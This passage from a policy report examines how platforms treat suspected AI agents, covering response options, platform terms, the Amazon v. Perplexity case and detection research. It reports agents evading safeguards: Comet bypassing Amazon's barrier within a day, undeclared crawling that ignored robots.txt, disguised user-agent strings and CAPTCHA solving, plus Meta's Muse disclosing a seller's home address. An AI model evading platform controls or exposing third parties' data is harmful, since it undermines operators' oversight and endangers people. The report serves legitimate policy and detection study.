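# How platforms should treat suspected AI agents when they cannot be sure

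## What a suspected AI agent is and what a platform can do about it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts on a platform, such as by browsing, posting, messaging or buying, with little step-by-step human direction. A platform is an online service, such as a marketplace, social network or messaging app, whose operator decides who may hold an account and what accounts may do. Many people now use agents to shop, read and write for them on platforms. Spammers and fraudsters use agents too, and the operator often cannot tell their agents from other people's, or tell either from a person.

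Suppose an account on a second-hand marketplace views 400 camera listings in an hour and sends 35 sellers nearly the same question about shutter count. The account could be run by a camera dealer using a saved message, an AI agent whose user asked it to find a good camera under $500, or a fraud tool looking for sellers who will accept payment outside the platform. The platform's operator sees much the same page loads and messages in each case, and must choose a response, even if that is only to wait.

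Real marketplaces are making this decision without settled rules. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026) described eBay and other online businesses improvising policies against personal agents while some users found ways around the policies.

### Agents and the people behind them

Plenty of software acts on platforms without being an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counted a product as an agent only if it met four conditions. The product had to work with little oversight and make decisions that matter. It had to pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It had to change things in its surroundings, not merely converse. Finally, it had to handle vague instructions across different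 tasks. A script that reloads one listing every minute fails most of these conditions, as does a chatbot that drafts a question for the user to copy and send to a seller.

There is a wide range between those cases and full automation. According to the index, ChatGPT Agent stops for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, while the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser continues on its own once a task has started. A platform can therefore know that software is operating an account without knowing whether the owner is approving every purchase or not watching at all.

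An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A delegated agent acts for a real user, within what that user has authorised and is entitled to do. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) say that the user can withdraw this authority and remains the account holder, that the agent can do nothing on the account that the user could not, and that delegation changes only how the user exercises rights she already has. An abusive agent is one used for spam, fraud, manipulation, intrusion or other conduct that the platform or the law would also forbid if a person did it. An agent that follows a fraudster's instructions to defraud people is abusive rather than delegated, because nobody is entitled to defraud. Some agents are neither. For example, an agent that misreads its instructions and buys three cameras has exceeded its authority without abusing anyone.

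### Four questions inside the word "bot"

Operators and users often call all automated software "bots". In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) complain that platforms draw few distinctions between malicious bots and agents with a user's express authority. The word "bot" conflates four questions: whether software is acting, whom it is acting for, what permission it has, and whether it is doing harm.

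A platform that knows software sent the 35 messages may still not know who wanted them sent. The shopper and the fraudster can use the same commercial product, and an agent that truthfully gives its product's name has not identified its principal. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) argues that detectors fail when they sort visitors into only "human" or "bot", because AI agents are a third class. A detector with that third class would be better at spotting the software but would not answer the other three questions.

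Both the user and the platform can give or refuse an agent permission, and the user's consent can matter a great deal in law without amounting to the platform's. For example, a shopper may have authorised every message an agent sends on a marketplace that forbids automated messaging. In a court dispute with Perplexity, Amazon objected to Comet's agent shopping on its site for Amazon's own customers. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, threw out a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The judges held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers in the sense of the main US anti-hacking statute (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They confined the ruling to that statute and the facts before them, and added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The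 court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

Whether a platform permits an agent also does not determine whether the agent causes harm. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Meta's agent, Muse, gave out a Facebook Marketplace seller's pickup address and arranged a deal, and a buyer turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home. Muse was not a fraud tool, and no detector was needed to identify it as Meta's. The opposite case came two months later on eBay. Each day, Muse searched the site for one shopper and sent him a digest of the watches on offer, including what they cost and how they would ship. After some weeks, the agent reported that eBay had blocked it. The digest placed no orders. *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026)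 notes that eBay's user agreement already prohibited agents that place orders without human review.

The same behaviour can also do more harm in some settings than in others. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with private messaging. An agent that compares listings mostly saves its user time, though it may also raise the platform's costs or weaken its fraud signals. An agent that summarises a group chat reads other people's messages without their authorisation.

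Each question needs different evidence. Typing rhythm and browser details can help show whether software is at work. The account's age and payment history provide some information about the principal, and the marketplace's terms and the user's instructions determine what is permitted. Evidence of harm comes from what the messages ask for and what sellers report. If the camera account asks sellers to accept payment off the site, the operator can act on that without knowing whether a person typed the request.

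### What the platform can do

An operator who is still unsure has options besides admitting or banning the account. The table lists responses roughly from mildest to harshest and applies each to the camera account.

| Response | What happens to the camera account | Cost to a genuine shopper if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | The platform records the activity more closely and changes nothing | Some privacy |
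| Slow down | The platform lets through ten messages an hour | A longer search; a good camera may sell in the meantime |
| Label | Sellers see a note that the account may be automated | Fewer replies |
| Ask for verification | The next message waits until someone completes a passkey prompt or a face scan | A minute's trouble, or a lockout for someone who cannot complete it |
| Limit reach | Messages land in a folder that sellers rarely open | Unexplained silence, unless the platform announces the limit |
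| Serve a decoy | The platform shows invented listings and records what the account does with them | Time and decisions spent on cameras that do not exist |
| Block | The platform refuses the agent's requests but leaves the account open | The shopper searches by hand |
| Close the account | The platform ends all use of the account | Loss of ratings, purchase history and access to open orders |

The order is only rough. A shopper who learns of a block can search by hand that afternoon, while an undisclosed limit on reach can last for months. A decoy may harm an honest user more than a refusal would, because the user may act on its contents.

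*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) gives some idea of how much users lose when a site interferes with their AI agent without refusing it outright. Six AI models answered questions from web pages, once using the copy a site served to a declared AI agent and once using the copy it served to an ordinary browser. Another model then judged whether a user would come away with materially different information. Because pages change between visits anyway, the researchers subtracted the rate of such differences between two browser visits. Above that baseline, the share of pages with materially different answers rose by 83 to 100 percentage points when the site refused the agent, 61 to 78 points when it shortened the page, and 31 to 60 points when it replaced the page. Shortening a page thus came fairly close to refusing it in its effect on the user, though the experiment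 covered only reading, not buying or messaging.

The platform also needs to know different things for each response. Labelling the camera account as automated is a mistake if the dealer typed the messages, however annoying they were. Asking for verification doesn't require the platform to claim that the account is automated, and it provides new but limited evidence. A completed passkey prompt suggests that a person was present at that moment, but a shopper can complete it while an agent does everything else. Closing the account is hard to justify by the use of software alone, unless the platform's rules forbid agents altogether, and harm is a stronger reason to do it.

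### Hidden from whom

A platform can use any of these responses openly, or hide it from any combination of the agent, the agent's principal, other users and the public.

Chen and colleagues found that a major news publisher served AI agents a page carrying a bank's sponsored copy, while browsers and Google's search crawler received the page without it. An agent that fetches only one copy of the page can't detect the difference. When a site refuses an agent, the agent receives an error or a challenge page, but its principal sees only the agent's answer and may not learn of the refusal unless the agent reports it. The watch shopper on eBay found out because Muse reported the block.

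A platform can hide a measure from other users while telling the account holder about it. If the marketplace tells the shopper that it has capped her messages at ten an hour, the sellers still see only a buyer who is slow to reply. Platforms may also be reticent with the public. eBay declined to tell journalists whether it had recently introduced new limits on agents, and such reticence is common across the web. Chen and colleagues tested popular sites using the names of agents that open pages at a user's request, and 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt, the public file of instructions for automated visitors, did not exclude those agents.

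A covert measure usually means a restriction or deception that the platform applies without telling the account or its principal. The definition refers to these parties because they could correct a mistake by explaining themselves, changing the agent's settings or going elsewhere. An overt measure is one the account can see, such as a label, a request for verification or an announced block. A platform can act overtly without publishing anything about its detection methods, as long as it tells each account what it has done.

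### From robots.txt to agents inside the browser

Websites dealt with automated visitors for decades before AI agents arrived. The first known web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, was the World Wide Web Wanderer, which an MIT student wrote in 1993 to measure the web's growth, according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). In 1994, the webmaster Martijn Koster created robots.txt because crawlers were overwhelming his site, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. A site uses this file to list which paths are open or closed, either to a crawler with a particular name or to all crawlers. A compliant crawler reads the file, finds the rules for its own name, and obeys the most specific rule that matches the page it wants. The crawler's operator chooses whether to comply. *RFC 9309*, the formal standard published in 2022 by Koster,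 Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises sites to use real security measures where they need to control access.

When visitors ignored robots.txt, sites looked for signs of automation. They checked the user-agent string, which is the name a browser or program gives for itself and which anyone can copy. They also checked whether the visitor's network address had a bad reputation, whether the browser was running without a visible window, and whether requests came faster than a person could make them. Sites gave visitors they were unsure about a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Pattison and colleagues judge that these signals, together with voluntary respect for robots.txt, worked well until about 2024. The signals worked because a typical bot differed from a person at a keyboard in that it downloaded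 pages at great speed with a bare program, often from a data centre.

An agent that drives an ordinary browser can lack all of those differences. *Mind the Web* (2025) distinguishes agents that run in a remote, isolated environment, agents that open a fresh browser on the user's machine, and agents that run as an extension in the browser the user already has open. The first two kinds start without the user's saved logins. Comet's agent also works in the user's own browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), it takes screenshots of what the user would see, sends them off and carries out the instructions that come back. The marketplace may therefore see a visit from the shopper's usual address and browser, already logged in. If a CAPTCHA appears, she can solve it herself or use an automated solver. Robots.txt helps little, because its rules address crawlers, and AI companies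 disagree about whether a visit made at a user's request counts as crawling. Some visitors have also evaded the rules. In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare documented Perplexity fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had excluded its declared crawler, which *terms.txt* (2026) cites as evidence of how little robots.txt can enforce.

Few agents announced themselves. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses that a site could check, while six used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and home or local IP addresses. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could verify where they came from. Platforms can still look for differences in typing, scrolling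 and mouse movement. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found these more informative than the browser's technical details when several agents share the same browser.

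## Decide which agents the platform admits

Whether a detector has made a mistake depends on what the platform forbids. Suppose the second-hand marketplace runs a detector that flags 300 accounts, all of them operated by software. Shoppers who asked an agent to find them something own 280 of the accounts, and fraudsters own the other 20. If the marketplace bans every agent, it can block all 300 without an error. If it admits delegated agents, the same blocks produce 280 false positives, meaning honest accounts treated as abusive. An operator who buys the detector before writing the rule therefore can't tell whether it works.

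eBay's block of the watch shopper's daily digest raises the same difficulty. Under eBay's clause against unreviewed orders, taken alone, the block was a mistake, because the digest bought nothing. Under a general ban on automated access it was correct enforcement. Because eBay would not discuss any new limits, outsiders can't say which it was.

A platform can set different rules for different actions. A marketplace, for example, could let agents read listings, cap the messages they send, and require the account holder to confirm each purchase.

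### What six platforms allow

Many platforms wrote their terms before agents could shop or write for anyone. Pattison and colleagues list the usual clauses, which forbid bots, automated access, scraping, sharing login details, or using content for machine learning. Amazon's older-style terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025).

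Amazon has since applied its terms to Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. "Unauthorized" here means without Amazon's permission, since the shoppers had sent Muse themselves. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*).

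| Platform | Rule and date | Scope and use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Conditions of Use, version of May 2025 | Bars robots and similar data-gathering tools. Amazon also tells agent makers that agents must act openly and that it decides which may take part. It put up a barrier to Comet in August 2025 and blocked Muse in September 2026. |
| eBay | User Agreement, 2026 | Bars agents that place orders without human review. eBay has also blocked Muse from compiling a digest of listings. |
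| LinkedIn | User Agreement, already in force when a court applied it in 2022 | Restricts automated access. The court found that the data company hiQ had breached it by scraping and using fake profiles. |
| WhatsApp | Terms of service, 2026 | Restrict automated access. |
| X | Statement by Nikita Bier, its head of product, 2026 | Threatens to ban any user who experiments with automated access in the style of OpenClaw, an agent program that can drive a browser where the user has already logged in. |
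| Wikipedia | Long-standing bot policy; "Tom" case of March 2026 | Operators need approval before a bot edits. Wikipedia banned TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been editing and creating articles. |

A ban on robots that gather data plainly covers a rival's price scraper, but it less clearly covers software that uses a customer's account to buy her a kettle. eBay's clause is more useful to a shopper because it concerns a particular action, and she can comply by reviewing the order. Under Wikipedia's rule, an operator knows what to do before starting. X's threat is much blunter because it puts a person's whole account at risk for an experiment, even if it harms no one.

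### The case for admitting delegated agents

Pattison and colleagues want the default to run the other way, and they propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

Delegation means that a user who is entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent. The argument is that the agent claims no access of its own, so blocking it overrides the user, just as a hospital overrides a patient when it ignores the surrogate she chose to decide on her treatment. Pattison and colleagues also compare an agent to a browser. They argue that a site should not make access depend on which browser a visitor prefers, and they see no reason to treat her agent differently.

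Platforms may stop a subscriber from lending her password to a friend, so one could argue that they may also stop her from giving it to an agent. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend gets something he would otherwise have paid for, whereas an agent would never have been a customer. This answer holds for the software but less surely for the company behind it. Amazon (2025) complained in its cease-and-desist letter that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. Pattison and colleagues would say that an agent that collects training data for its maker while shopping has exceeded the user's authority. That is a reasonable limit, but a platform can rarely see what data the maker keeps, so someone would have to audit the maker.

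Platforms should disclose what access they give agents, what they block and why. Agents should identify themselves and whom they act for. But if a person could have visited anonymously herself, her agent should by default have to show only that somebody authorised it.

At present, neither platforms nor agent developers have much reason to make the first concession. Ropes & Gray note that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store, and that Perplexity then declined to send a user-agent string that Amazon could have used to recognise and block Comet. Amazon's complaint that Comet hid itself was fair, but Amazon would have excluded Comet if it had identified itself. A platform that wants agents to identify themselves has to commit to admitting at least some of those that do.

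Proportional restriction allows a platform to limit agents only in response to a concrete risk. The evidence can come from incidents and audits, or from safety tests that establish a credible way for the harm to happen. A restriction must then pass a three-part test that Pattison and colleagues take from constitutional law:

1. It is rationally connected to its aim, meaning that it is well suited to advancing it.
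2. It is necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. It is proportionate in the narrow sense, meaning that its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose the camera marketplace bans all agents to reduce fraud. The ban would remove some fraud tools, although fraudsters are the users least likely to obey it. It probably isn't necessary, because the marketplace could instead block messages that ask for payment outside the site, which would also catch fraudsters who type their own messages. If blocking those messages stopped much less fraud than a ban, the operator would still have to weigh the fraud prevented against the time honest shoppers would lose and the sales sellers would miss.

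Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud, safety, third parties' privacy and the prevention of unlawful conduct as grounds for restriction. They reject locking in users' data, protecting a competitive position, and speculation about what might go wrong. The scheme's weakness is that a platform would apply the test to itself, using evidence that few others can see, whereas constitutional courts apply it to governments. The test constrains a platform only if an outsider can check the answer. US law does not yet provide for that, though Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, addresses similar issues.

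### Load, advertising, privacy and spaces for people

Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may produce 20 times the traffic of a human user. The figure is hearsay, but a large multiple is plausible because an agent can open every result, while a person might open three. Most of the current load comes from crawlers collecting training data. Cloudflare's data for the sites it protects suggest that these crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as delegated agents in 2025. The three principles do not protect these crawlers.

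Even when delegated agents strain a server, a platform applying the necessity test would try a rate limit or a charge before a ban. Agents can usually tolerate the delay a rate limit causes. Impersonation is a harder problem than server load, because once assistants get better treatment, operators of training-data crawlers have a strong incentive to disguise them as shopping assistants. Admission therefore depends on identification that is hard to fake.

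Advertising is a harder objection. An agent may not load the advertisements, and if it does, the user doesn't see them. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law already lets people use ad blockers, and conclude that protecting one advertising model doesn't justify banning agents. They add that large platforms have themselves shown publishers' work in ways that cost the publishers revenue. The comparison with ad blockers is imperfect, because someone with an ad blocker still sees the site's own recommendations, while someone with an agent may see only the answer. Elsewhere, Pattison and colleagues soften their position by allowing cost-based restrictions where a platform's needs are at stake. This would seem to let a small ad-funded forum refuse agents that Amazon would have to admit. Charging agents for access is a middle option. Some publishers already sell AI companies access to their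 articles, and agents could make payments too small for a person to bother considering one at a time.

The user's consent is a weaker reason to admit an agent when the agent handles other people's information. Zhang and Xu exclude from protection any automation that exposes third parties' data outside the task the user authorised. But an agent can expose that data while staying within its task. If a shopper tells an assistant like Comet's to answer her messages, it sends screenshots of her inbox to its maker, and the sellers who wrote to her never agreed to that. The marketplace could reasonably admit such an agent to public listings but keep it out of the inbox, which would protect those sellers without banning the agent altogether.

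Pattison and colleagues allow platforms to keep agents out of spaces meant for people to talk to each other, such as support groups, but they treat this as an exception that needs concrete justification. Their main case is TomWikiAssist, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude model. Volunteers noticed it quickly, it said that it was an AI, and Wikipedia banned it, which Pattison and colleagues consider compatible with their principles. One such agent is a small nuisance, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review articles.

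Wikipedia can at least count the harm in hours of reviewing. In a bereavement group, members would stop trusting that a person is replying, and the operator may have no evidence of this until they have left. A proportionality test that required past incidents would come too late. Such a group has to rely mainly on the allowance for anticipated harm, and it seems right to let it decide in advance that it wants only people.

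### Who invests when the platform can refuse

Zhang and Xu argue on economic grounds for a conditional right to delegate. They treat the choice between operating an account by hand and through an agent as a piece of property that somebody must control. This property is separate from the platform's servers and data, which belong to the platform no matter who controls the choice.

The three parties in their model are the user, the company that provides her agent, and the platform. Each invests before they agree on how to share the gains. The user works out and tests a routine, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform maintains logins and fraud controls. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

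Control affects how much each party receives. In an invented example, the user, provider and platform together create gains worth 90. If the platform can veto agents, the user and provider can create nothing without it, and each party receives 30. If the user has a protected right to delegate, she and the provider can create, say, 60 without the platform's cooperation. They then receive 40 each, and the platform receives 10.

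Suppose the user can spend 5 on a better routine that would add 12 to the gains. Under the veto she would receive only 4 of the 12, so she doesn't spend the money, although the routine is worth more than it costs. If she has the protected right and the routine is just as useful without the platform's cooperation, she receives 6 and goes ahead. Economists call the problem under the veto "hold-up", where people invest too little because someone else can demand a share once the money is spent.

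An unconditional right to delegate creates a different problem. Suppose the provider could spend 5 on a safeguard that would spare sellers 12 in losses. The sellers take no part in the bargain, so the provider gains nothing from the safeguard and leaves it out.

Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", which gives an agent that meets verifiable standards a right of access that the platform cannot refuse merely because the agent is software. The standards cover the user's authorisation, her ability to withdraw it, audit records, rate limits, sparing use of data, and security. The platform can still exclude any agent that fails to meet them. The right never covers defeating CAPTCHAs, overriding access controls or general scraping.

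In the model, user control does better where the user's and provider's efforts create most of the value, as in comparison shopping, while platform control does better where the main concerns are identity, private social connections or harm to others, as in messaging. Zhang and Xu's simulations use assumed values and are not estimates of any real dispute, so a marketplace can't use them to work out how much investment its ban deters. Certification also gives some of the power to whoever writes the standard, and a platform that wrote its own could set terms that only its own agent met.

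### Commercial reasons to keep agents out

A platform that sells advertising or runs its own assistant can profit from excluding other companies' agents, even harmless ones. Amazon has both motives. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes the dispute alongside Amazon's launch of Rufus, its shopping chatbot, and its tests of Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. In August 2025, Amazon also changed its robots.txt file to exclude automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about advertisements, sponsored results and upselling than about quick purchases.

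Some of Amazon's objections do concern its control over what shoppers see. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalisation and show people products without regard to their history. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon objected that Comet did not offer customers the option to add an item to an existing delivery. These may be losses for some shoppers, but a shopper who prefers her agent's choice to Amazon's has presumably accepted them, and she can return to the ordinary page at any time.

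Amazon has other objections that would matter even if it sold no advertising. It says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and cannot see them. An audit could settle how Muse handles credentials. A platform whose real concern was credentials would have reason to admit an agent that passed.

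A commercial motive therefore justifies examining a restriction closely, but it doesn't prove that the stated reason is false. It helps to check whether the platform holds its own agent to the same rule. Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. By that standard, a shop that doesn't want Buy For Me on its website should be able to refuse it as easily as Amazon refuses Muse.

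US competition law does little to force platforms to admit agents. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help competitors, and Pattison and colleagues expect platforms to cite this in defense of blocking. They see a stronger basis for challenging blocks in cases where a company redesigned a product only to shut out rivals. For example, a court ruled against the medical firm C.R. Bard after it changed its biopsy gun with no effect except to exclude other makers' needles. This argument would be much harder to use against a platform that can point to some security benefit from blocking agents.

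### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case on delegated agents began as a private disagreement. Amazon asked Perplexity in late 2024 to keep its agents out of the store, and Perplexity agreed, but it began sending them again when it released Comet. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent the cease-and-desist letter on October 31, and sued in November.

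Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute, and on its Californian equivalent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company suing under the federal act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

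An earlier case seemed to favour Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their login details, and that continuing to use the platform after a cease-and-desist letter breaks the act. No court had yet applied that rule to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

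On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. She found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission regardless of what its users had allowed. The order barred Comet's agent from password-protected Amazon accounts and required Perplexity to delete the data it had collected, as Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon* reported. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it on March 17.

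The Ninth Circuit then vacated the injunction on August 4 without deciding whose permission counts. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that word to mean a person. They classed the assistant as a tool, "however advanced". They read "access" to mean entering the computer system itself. On the evidence before them, only the customer's own computer had exchanged data with Amazon's, and Perplexity's servers had communicated only with the customer's computer. The customer had therefore used software to access Amazon's system herself.

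The court used this reasoning to distinguish *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused, because Amazon's interpretation might have made people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Although the state law defines access more broadly, it also depends on who accesses a computer or causes the access.

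Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, which the judges found weak and abstract. Its cybersecurity concerns did not convince them. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost). EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

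The ruling does not establish a general right to use agents. It came at a preliminary stage, so it concerns Amazon's likely success on the evidence so far. Cooley note that the result could change if an AI company exercised more control over its agent or if the company's servers communicated directly with the site. *Power Ventures* also still stands. A platform could try to rely on it against an agent that browses from its maker's data centre, even if the shopper using that agent wanted the same thing as a Comet user.

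Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that Amazon relied on contract law in the complaint and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could matter a good deal because the finding on access depends on what those servers did.

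### What platforms may still do

The court declined to make Perplexity stay out under the anti-hacking statutes, but it did not require Amazon to let Comet in. According to Ropes & Gray, platforms can still use measures including logins and other access controls, bot detection, rate limits and user-agent requirements. Amazon began blocking Muse on September 20, less than seven weeks after the ruling, and according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

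Platforms have lost a strong legal remedy for when a technical measure fails, at least against agents built like Comet. Amazon had alleged that Comet evaded its barrier, but the judges still found that Perplexity had probably not accessed the store. The ruling may also make detection harder. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, observes that developers now have a powerful incentive to run agents through users' own browsers and devices. Those agents look most like the user.

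The other route is contract, which the court expressly left open. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and for a shopping agent that usually means the customer. Amazon can close her account or sue her for breach, but neither is a good way to treat someone who was trying to buy something. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman worried that wider use of such terms would expose ordinary people to legal risk whenever they visited a site without first checking its rules. He also acknowledged that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and might expect the law to support them.

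A platform can sometimes take legal action against an agent's developer as well. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that scraping public pages was not unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but LinkedIn later won its contract claim against hiQ, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Terms of service are less useful against scrapers that haven't logged in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court allowed a company to scrape while logged off.

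Ropes & Gray also mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels, a claim for interference with someone's property. Trespass depends on the burden to the platform's machines. In 2000 a court stopped an auction aggregator whose crawler made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of its employees, because he had not damaged or impaired its servers. One shopper's agent will rarely come near the load that eBay's servers bore from the crawler, but the combined traffic from all users of a popular agent might.

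The wording of a platform's terms matters more since the ruling because much of the platform's remaining power depends on them. The camera marketplace's terms could allow an agent to read public listings and send up to ten messages an hour if it identifies itself, bar it from opening the inbox, and require the account holder to confirm each purchase. Under those terms, it would be a mistake to block a declared agent that has sent six messages in an hour or to let through an undeclared one that has sent sixty.

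## Measure how well agents can be told from people

To enforce terms like these, the marketplace has to find the agents that don't declare themselves, which is most of them. Arkose Labs, which sells online fraud protection, reported that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it recorded between July and September 2026 carried no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Arkose has a commercial interest in a high figure, but Staufer and colleagues similarly found that only one of the 30 products in their survey signed its requests.

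A detector therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. In 2026 several research groups tested this approach, and their best detectors caught nearly every agent in the laboratory. But the groups compared those agents with rather few people, and they were trying to recognise software, not to judge whether its user was honest.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to collect is the name a visitor declares, but that name can mislead and is unverified unless a cryptographic signature backs it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 414,210 visits to one marketplace in which bots posed as an AI agent while testing stolen passwords, and a real agent that passed for a desktop browser. Honest agents also have a reason not to declare themselves, since Chen and colleagues found that about one site in five refused an agent that did.

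A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from, such as a data centre, a home or an office. This can expose an agent that runs on its maker's servers, as ChatGPT Agent and Manus do. It reveals little about Comet or Claude for Chrome, which use the user's own computer and connection. Operators can change addresses easily, and many people may share one. If somebody on a university network runs a spam tool, the address can get a bad reputation that affects every student who uses it.

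Fingerprints describe the visitor's software and machine. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it first sends an unencrypted message listing the encryption methods and options it supports. The list and its order depend on the software, so a site can condense them into a short code and compare it with the codes of known programs. A script in the page can then collect the screen size, fonts, plug-ins and time zone, which form a browser fingerprint. These details sometimes contradict each other. For example, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while pasting text with a keyboard shortcut that Macs don't use.

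A fingerprint does not show who is using the browser. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) found that ordinary Chrome had the same connection fingerprints as several automated set-ups. Wang and colleagues found that three agents (OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use) produced identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. A shopper who browses by hand in Comet would presumably have much the same fingerprint as Comet's agent.

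Pointer movement and typing are more revealing. In the sessions that Wang and colleagues recorded, people moved the pointer in a continuous path, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked. Manus left an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes and Skyvern, another open-source agent, left 9.5 milliseconds, while people typed far more slowly and irregularly. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Contrary to what one might expect, people pressed the delete and backspace keys about as often as Manus and Skyvern did, and ChatGPT Agent scrolled for longer than the people did.

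*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* examined why agents can be detected from their movement. The useful evidence came from the automation tool that drove the browser, which clicked without first producing the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse produces. The researchers had expected to rely on the pauses while a model computes its next step, but they could drop all four of their measures of such pauses and bursts without missing an agent. Because the detector had learned to recognise the tool rather than the AI, it may miss an agent that works through a different tool.

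An account's history is a different kind of evidence because it concerns the principal. Years of completed sales, a stable payment card and no complaints suggest an honest owner, but they don't show who is operating the account today. An owner who started using an agent this morning has the same history as she had yesterday. A new account has no history. Wang and colleagues recorded only single visits, so their detector could not use account history.

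The text of a message can show harm directly, but it is poor evidence of who operates the account. A shopper who runs her own account may paste in a question that a chatbot drafted. If the camera dealer uses software to send his saved message, a program sent it 35 times even though a person wrote it. In one task, Wang and colleagues had agents write a long forum reply, but their detector measured how the text was entered in the box and ignored its content. A social network therefore can't infer from their success whether it could recognise AI-written posts, or accounts that publish them.

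### What the laboratory experiments found

Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop, or read and answer a forum thread. They sent seven agents (Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern) to the site 1,000 times each. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions. The researchers trained a classifier on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

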